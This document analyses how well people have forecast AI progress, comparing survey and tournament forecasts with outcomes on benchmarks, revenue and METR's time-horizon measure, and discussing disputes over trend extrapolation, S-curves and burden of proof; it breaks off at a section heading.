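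In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt offered prize money to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's own group had collected. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Models improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising video clips and somewhat more slowly at resisting deliberately altered images.

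The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss much smaller. But Samotsvety, a paid team of forecasters with a good record, also underestimated progress, giving only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% as late as 2026.

Trend extrapolation couldn't have helped in 2021, because MATH was new and only a couple of models had attempted it. A no-change forecast would have been 6.9%, less accurate than the forecasters' 12.7%. One commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested using the history of other new benchmarks as a reference class. For example, scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

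By July 2022, there were two MATH scores to extrapolate from. Because a score can't exceed 100%, it makes sense to extrapolate the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which had grown about 14-fold in ten months. Another 14-fold increase would have put the score at 93% by June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this score fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, which he had made by listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. His forecast was much closer than the extrapolation, which relied on a single large jump.

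### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament it ran in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. They finished on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 172 questions, 38 have since been resolved, including four on AI benchmarks or competitions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

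| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have been more accurate about AI because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, not because they knew more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts also expected faster progress in green technology, where they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million,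 but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups had nearly identical scores.

The tournament is also one of the few to compare people's forecasts with simple rules. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change forecast or an extrapolation of the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the trend. This comparison pools all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules do well. On the AI questions, a no-change forecast would have been far too low.

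### A year that forecasters got nearly right

AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, most of whom it found through X and its newsletter (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the sample was far from typical of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

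| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; expert reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
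| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except those for Cybench. Respondents who shared their reasoning on Cybench often failed to extend its trend, or assumed that companies would avoid publicising high hacking scores. Revenue surprised respondents most. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

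The FrontierMath forecasts show how much timing can matter. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had scored about 24% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

People who forecast benchmarks well don't seem to share a view about the distant future. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction. So near-term accuracy is not a reason to believe one forecaster's AGI date over another's.

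AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, with questions on where benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's speedup of programmers will stand at the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave the survey's closing date as 25 January. In a matching prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the probability of a doubling time under four months was slightly more than half.

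### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying LEAP, a fixed panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys run monthly, according to the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One round, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven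 months of the year remained.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also raised her forecast for the 50% time horizon. In mid-January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In February METR estimated that the next version, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In her follow-up, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

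The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

She had erred in the other direction a year earlier. Her forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low.

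### Who missed by the most

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated AI progress, experts by the least, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that someone who expected things leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

His own forecasts as a LEAP panellist were higher than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

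Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion by July. Panellists also expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, followed in November by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported that Alpöge had found with Claude.

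AI researchers had already been moving their forecasts earlier. When Korzekwa and other researchers at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Forecasters who use all their information should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that they are reacting too slowly. One large revision doesn't establish this, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and surprised many people.

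### What a plain trend would have said

A fair comparison uses only what forecasters could have known at the time. For the 2025 revenue question, many respondents said they extended past growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $14 billion, but that starting figure was out of date. Tripling the true value, about $6.4 billion, gives $19 billion. On a log scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half of the gap between the median forecast and the outcome. The rest came from growth speeding up to nearly five times a year, which the past trend didn't show.

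The simplest trend forecast for 2026 repeats the growth of 2025, when revenue rose 4.75-fold, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. That gives $144 billion by December 2026. Cotra forecast $110 billion, which she described as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6-fold. The trend implies about $75 billion by the end of July, when the actual figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was over $100 billion. Even a forecaster who extended the fastest growth yet seen would have been too low at that point.

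Forecasters could extrapolate the time horizon from either of two trends. From 2019 to 2025, the record doubled slightly less than twice a year. Continuing that trend puts the 80% horizon at about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, almost exactly the median forecast of the experts and superforecasters. The recent trend was faster. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, which gives 5.5 to 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he judged this to be on track.

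FrontierMath is harder to extrapolate. In January 2025 there was no usable trend, because the benchmark was about two months old and nearly all its progress had come from one announcement. A year later there was some history, but the forecast depended heavily on where the trend started. Extending the ratio of right to wrong answers from the 2% score of November 2024 gives 95% by the end of 2026. Starting a month later, from o3, which scored 18.7% when Epoch AI tested it, gives 67%.

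Epoch AI also combines 37 benchmarks into a single index, which provides a steadier trend. In January 2026 the best model scored 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. One more year at that rate corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath. Cotra expected progress to slow near the top of the scale, so she lowered her forecast to about 80%.

| Question | Forecast made | Human forecast | Plain trend | Outcome |
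|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | None | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | July 2022 | Slightly above the outcome (Steinhardt) | At least 93% | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | None | 40.7% |
| AI revenue, end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $14 billion to $19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 80% (Cotra) | 85% | 94% by September |
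| AI revenue, end of 2026 | January 2026 | $110 billion (Cotra) | $144 billion | Over $100 billion by July |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.5 hours, or 5.5 to 6.4 on the recent trend | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

These few comparisons favour trend extrapolation once a measure has at least a year of history. People who departed from a recent trend mostly forecast values below it. Todd says he did the same, with many of his forecasts falling halfway between the older, slower trend and the one since 2024. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, instead of from 10% to 20%.

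A similar dispute concerned when AI systems would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver thought this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

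The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of bots against its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores, where zero is a tie. They were −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. Someone extending that series in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind, but they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer, which is effectively a tie.

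### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trend extrapolation predicts the rate of improvement well once models have some competence at a task, but badly when they can't yet do it at all. His examples are forecasts that proved too slow. In one from 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and put human-level AI a century or more away.

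Forecasts made without a trend can also be much too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020 and did not begin a small service in one city until 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

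Hinton's prediction is one of four misses among the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The other misses are that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one success is the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The code forecast came true about a year late at one company, though not for programming in general. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

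*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a mixed record. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that reality has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But AI was speeding up programmers' work much less than in the scenario, and public concern, by the chosen survey measure, had not grown. Economic effects have been slower than technical ones. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there hasn't been one.

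### Do the questions favour fast progress?

The best score so far on a benchmark can only rise, so anyone who checks forecasts early will find the low ones wrong first. If a model scores 40% in March, a forecast of 30% has already failed, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the deadline. This affects both Cotra's review in February and Todd's in October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it can't yet count as a miss.

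The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids this problem because Epoch AI scored it after the year ended. Four of the five benchmarks finished above the median forecast, two only barely, and one finished below. So people who followed AI closely modestly underestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue. Early scoring also can't explain misses as large as 12.7% against 50.3% on MATH, or 32% against 94% on FrontierMath.

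The choice of questions matters too. Forecasters need measurable outcomes, and AI developers can more easily train models on tasks that have them. In January 2026, Cotra chose two practical tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. By August, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, both of which she had put at 80%. They had probably also produced a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and organising a wedding was far off.

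She estimated that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Lists of bold public claims bias the record in the opposite direction. The ledger of failed predictions covers the "loudest" ones, and predictions get attention by promising something dramatic soon. State of AI Report (2026) grades its own yearly predictions, which avoids selecting other people's worst. Of its ten predictions for the following year, two came true, five partly came true and three failed.

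The questions scored so far also have short horizons. Nobody can yet check the LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI, or the superforecasters' 2047. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

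## AI trend lines and the dispute over S-curves

Much of the argument about AI's future rests on one chart, METR's plot of models' time horizons against their release dates. The AI Futures Project called time horizon the best available measure for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Critics have questioned how METR calculates a horizon, whether the line will stay straight, and what a long horizon implies about AI at work.

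### From pass and fail to hours

METR starts with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade as pass or fail. To find a task's length, it pays skilled contractors to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it estimates the length. A model then attempts every task several times.

For each model, METR fits a curve to these results. As METR describes it, the chance p that the model completes a task of length t is:

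p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give an h of about 12 hours and imply a β of about 0.6. The model should therefore complete 75% of two-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

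The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success varies between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

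### How fast the line rises

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Its March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that doubling may have sped up to every four months in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 in January and recalculated the doubling time.

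| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The forecaster's choice of start date therefore matters far more than the small scatter of points around the line. The choice of tasks matters too. New tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line since 2023 steeper although the models had not changed.

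By May 2026 the best models were close to exceeding what the test could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on evidence from Anthropic.

METR extended the test in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is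 still doubling about every 3.6 months.

That is close to what the January fits implied. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling every 89 days reaches 40 hours in July, one every 131 days reaches it in late September, and one every 196 days reaches it in January 2027.

### An S-curve fitted to fifteen models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that were the best when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which implied that growth had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

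Most of that gap comes from how they measured error. They fitted the S-curve to minimize squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both an early GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. In minutes, the errors are about 1 and 35, so after squaring, the newer model counts about a thousand times as much. In logarithms, the two errors count equally. A curve fitted in minutes will therefore follow the last few models closely, and models from before 2024 will have almost no effect on it.

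Anyone who cares only about the next few months might reasonably give recent models more weight. But the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows in proportion to the estimates themselves, which favours fitting the curve to logarithms. METR's 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of the central estimate has no real advantage over one that passes within 18.

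Ge and colleagues also scored METR's exponential on a measure that METR had not fitted it to, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Another of their results shows how unfair it is. They tried a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, and its squared error was 2,875, over eight times that of the plain version. If both models had been fitted to minimize squared error in minutes, the flexible one would have done at least as well. It scored badly because they had fitted it to pass and fail results instead.

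In their second argument, which doesn't depend on the first curve, they treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities. Base ability comes from training larger models on more data, and reasoning ability is what companies began to add in 2024. They fit a separate S-curve to each, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The horizon can keep growing while one ability levels off, because the other is still rising, so it looks exponential on a chart until both have levelled off. On this view, someone who extends METR's line is assuming another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

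This is a sensible explanation of why AI progress might stop, and it resembles the way jets took over from propellers. However, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about several equally steep S-curves multiplied together, which implies that percentage growth should decline gradually as each curve levels off. In METR's data, percentage growth is rising. That could happen if reasoning improves more steeply than base ability did, but then the early data would give little warning of when the rise will end.

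### What the next models scored

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their first curve, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. The table compares this ceiling with later estimates.

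| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 95% range | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 228 tasks | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

METR published the first of these readings on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. On its own, it was weak evidence against the plateau because the ranges for Opus 4.5 include the ceiling, but the range for Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper, excludes it. By May, the record 80% horizon of 3.1 hours had almost reached the ceiling the curve implied for the 50% horizon.

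The two-part model did better, but its projection was also too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, until about July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a little over six hours by July, half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February.

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of solar and fertility projections that repeatedly showed trends flattening too early. He concludes that exponential growth must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. He chose these cases because they failed, and a similar list of exponential trends that people extended for too long could include clock speeds and nuclear power.

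Ge and colleagues could reply that they wrote that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that their goal was to expose fragile forecasts, not to make a rigorous one. The new readings refute their first curve but not their general claim that such forecasts are fragile. METR largely agrees that S-curves are fragile, and it rejected a logistic fit because early data can't determine the ceiling. But that is a reason to distrust a fitted exponential as much as a fitted plateau.

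A forecast of a slowdown is easier to test if it names a cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than those budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same doubling time reported in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

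### How firm a reading is

METR's test has few long tasks. In the January version, 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None took more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the curve is poorly constrained at that end, so the model's estimated horizon depends on choices about the rest of the data. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several ways.

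| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The second row looks absurd because giving the model better marks shortens its horizon. Under the standard curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which extends the curve at the long end, where few results constrain it. Another error, which METR had already corrected in March 2026, had lengthened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

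METR adjusts its task lengths because people differ in how long they take. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. METR corrects for this by extrapolating, and says the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these calculations.

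METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But the analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, which would change the slope.

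An error of a factor of two in the latest horizon shifts a forecast by one doubling time, or three to seven months. The growth rate matters more as the forecast gets longer. Going from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings, which is 11 months at the fastest rate in METR's January table and two years at the slowest.

### Did someone choose the metric because it looks straight?

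Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about smooth trends in published conversations in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that people can nearly always find a quantity that grew smoothly in hindsight, but nobody knows beforehand which quantity it will be, or what abilities will appear when it reaches a given value. Christiano replied that when many people work on a valuable problem, they tend to improve on each other's results in small steps, so weaker versions of any important AI should come first.

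Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they differed, and settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought it unlikely.

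The worry applies to time horizons because whether their trend is a straight line depends on the units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling progress exponential, or saying that it has hit a wall, requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI has this property. A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, whatever happens to the underlying ability, and measuring ability in hours of human work may distort it in other ways.

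Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found one such distortion. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

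The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of late 2024, so some of the fast growth in those years may be due to the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and the best model's horizon rose about twelvefold over the next year.

Those later readings are also the best answer here to Yudkowsky's objection. METR may have chosen its measure because the points up to March 2025 lay on a line, but it could not have selected the points that came afterwards. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives 3.3 hours a year later, and doubling every four months gives 8 hours. METR's range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes 8 hours but not 3.3. So the measure kept its predictive value, but the line was less straight than it had looked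 and curved upwards.

### Growth assumed to be faster than exponential

If a trend line bends upwards, forecasters might extrapolate more boldly and expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason to expect this. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but they can usually work on different parts of a month-long project at the same time. If that is true of most long work, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work with copies of itself to complete projects of any length. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

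The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that such a curve decides the result almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65 months, and the whole infinite series takes 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever it was at the start.

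This table shows how long a model would need to reach tasks that take one working month from two starting points, the second sixty times weaker than the first.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

The weaker start delays the result by 27 months if doubling is steady but by only eight if the curve accelerates. Because the measured horizon has so little influence, the forecast depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thinks acceleration is and how strong they expect it to be.

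The forecasters defended the curve by arguing that growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. An AI that can do whatever people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. They also argued that each doubling may require fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project. These are reasonable grounds for including such a curve, but they don't show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

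The early results are mixed. In a thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter read the accelerating curve on the *AI 2027* chart as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and the longest was still only 3.1 hours in May 2026. But doubling times shortened after 2023, and a forecaster who kept assuming seven months would have missed this.

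### From task length to general ability

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day's work. Its contractors know as little about the project as a new hire, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks are also cleaner than most real ones, and AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

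One reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's combined benchmark index.

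Agents have longer time horizons when their instructions are very precise. Cotra estimated in March that they already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on tightly specified projects, such as writing a C compiler. Horizons are much shorter on ordinary company work. For the best model on 1 September 2026, Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, converted from benchmark scores, with company figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

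If the ratio between the two kinds of horizon were constant, METR's doubling time would still apply to real work, with a delay. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations did. He also lists objections to his comparison: the index he converts from may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's internal series also covers only a few months, so a forecaster who prefers it to METR's has little trend to extend.

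## Who should carry the burden of proof about AI

People who disagree about AI's future often say the burden of proof lies with the other side. The phrase can refer to what we should expect by default, who must make the case, or how much evidence an action requires. A criminal trial keeps these separate. Courts convict most defendants, so someone who knows only that a trial is under way should expect a conviction. The prosecution still has to make the case, and the defence may stay silent. The police may arrest a suspect on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict, because a wrongful arrest does less harm than a wrongful conviction.

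In arguments about forecasts, "burden of proof" can mean a low starting probability, a duty to give reasons in a debate, or the amount of evidence needed before acting. For example, the claim that AI will do most remote work (work that a person can do entirely on a computer) by the end of 2036 starts at 12.5% under the persistence rule, because AI hasn't done so in seventy years of research. Supporters of the claim need evidence to raise that figure. But a sceptic who predicts that AI progress will stop next year has also made a forecast and should give reasons for it. And if a government can draw up an emergency plan for a few million dollars, a 12.5% chance is probably enough to justify it, so opponents of the plan have the harder case to make.

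### How heavy a low starting probability is

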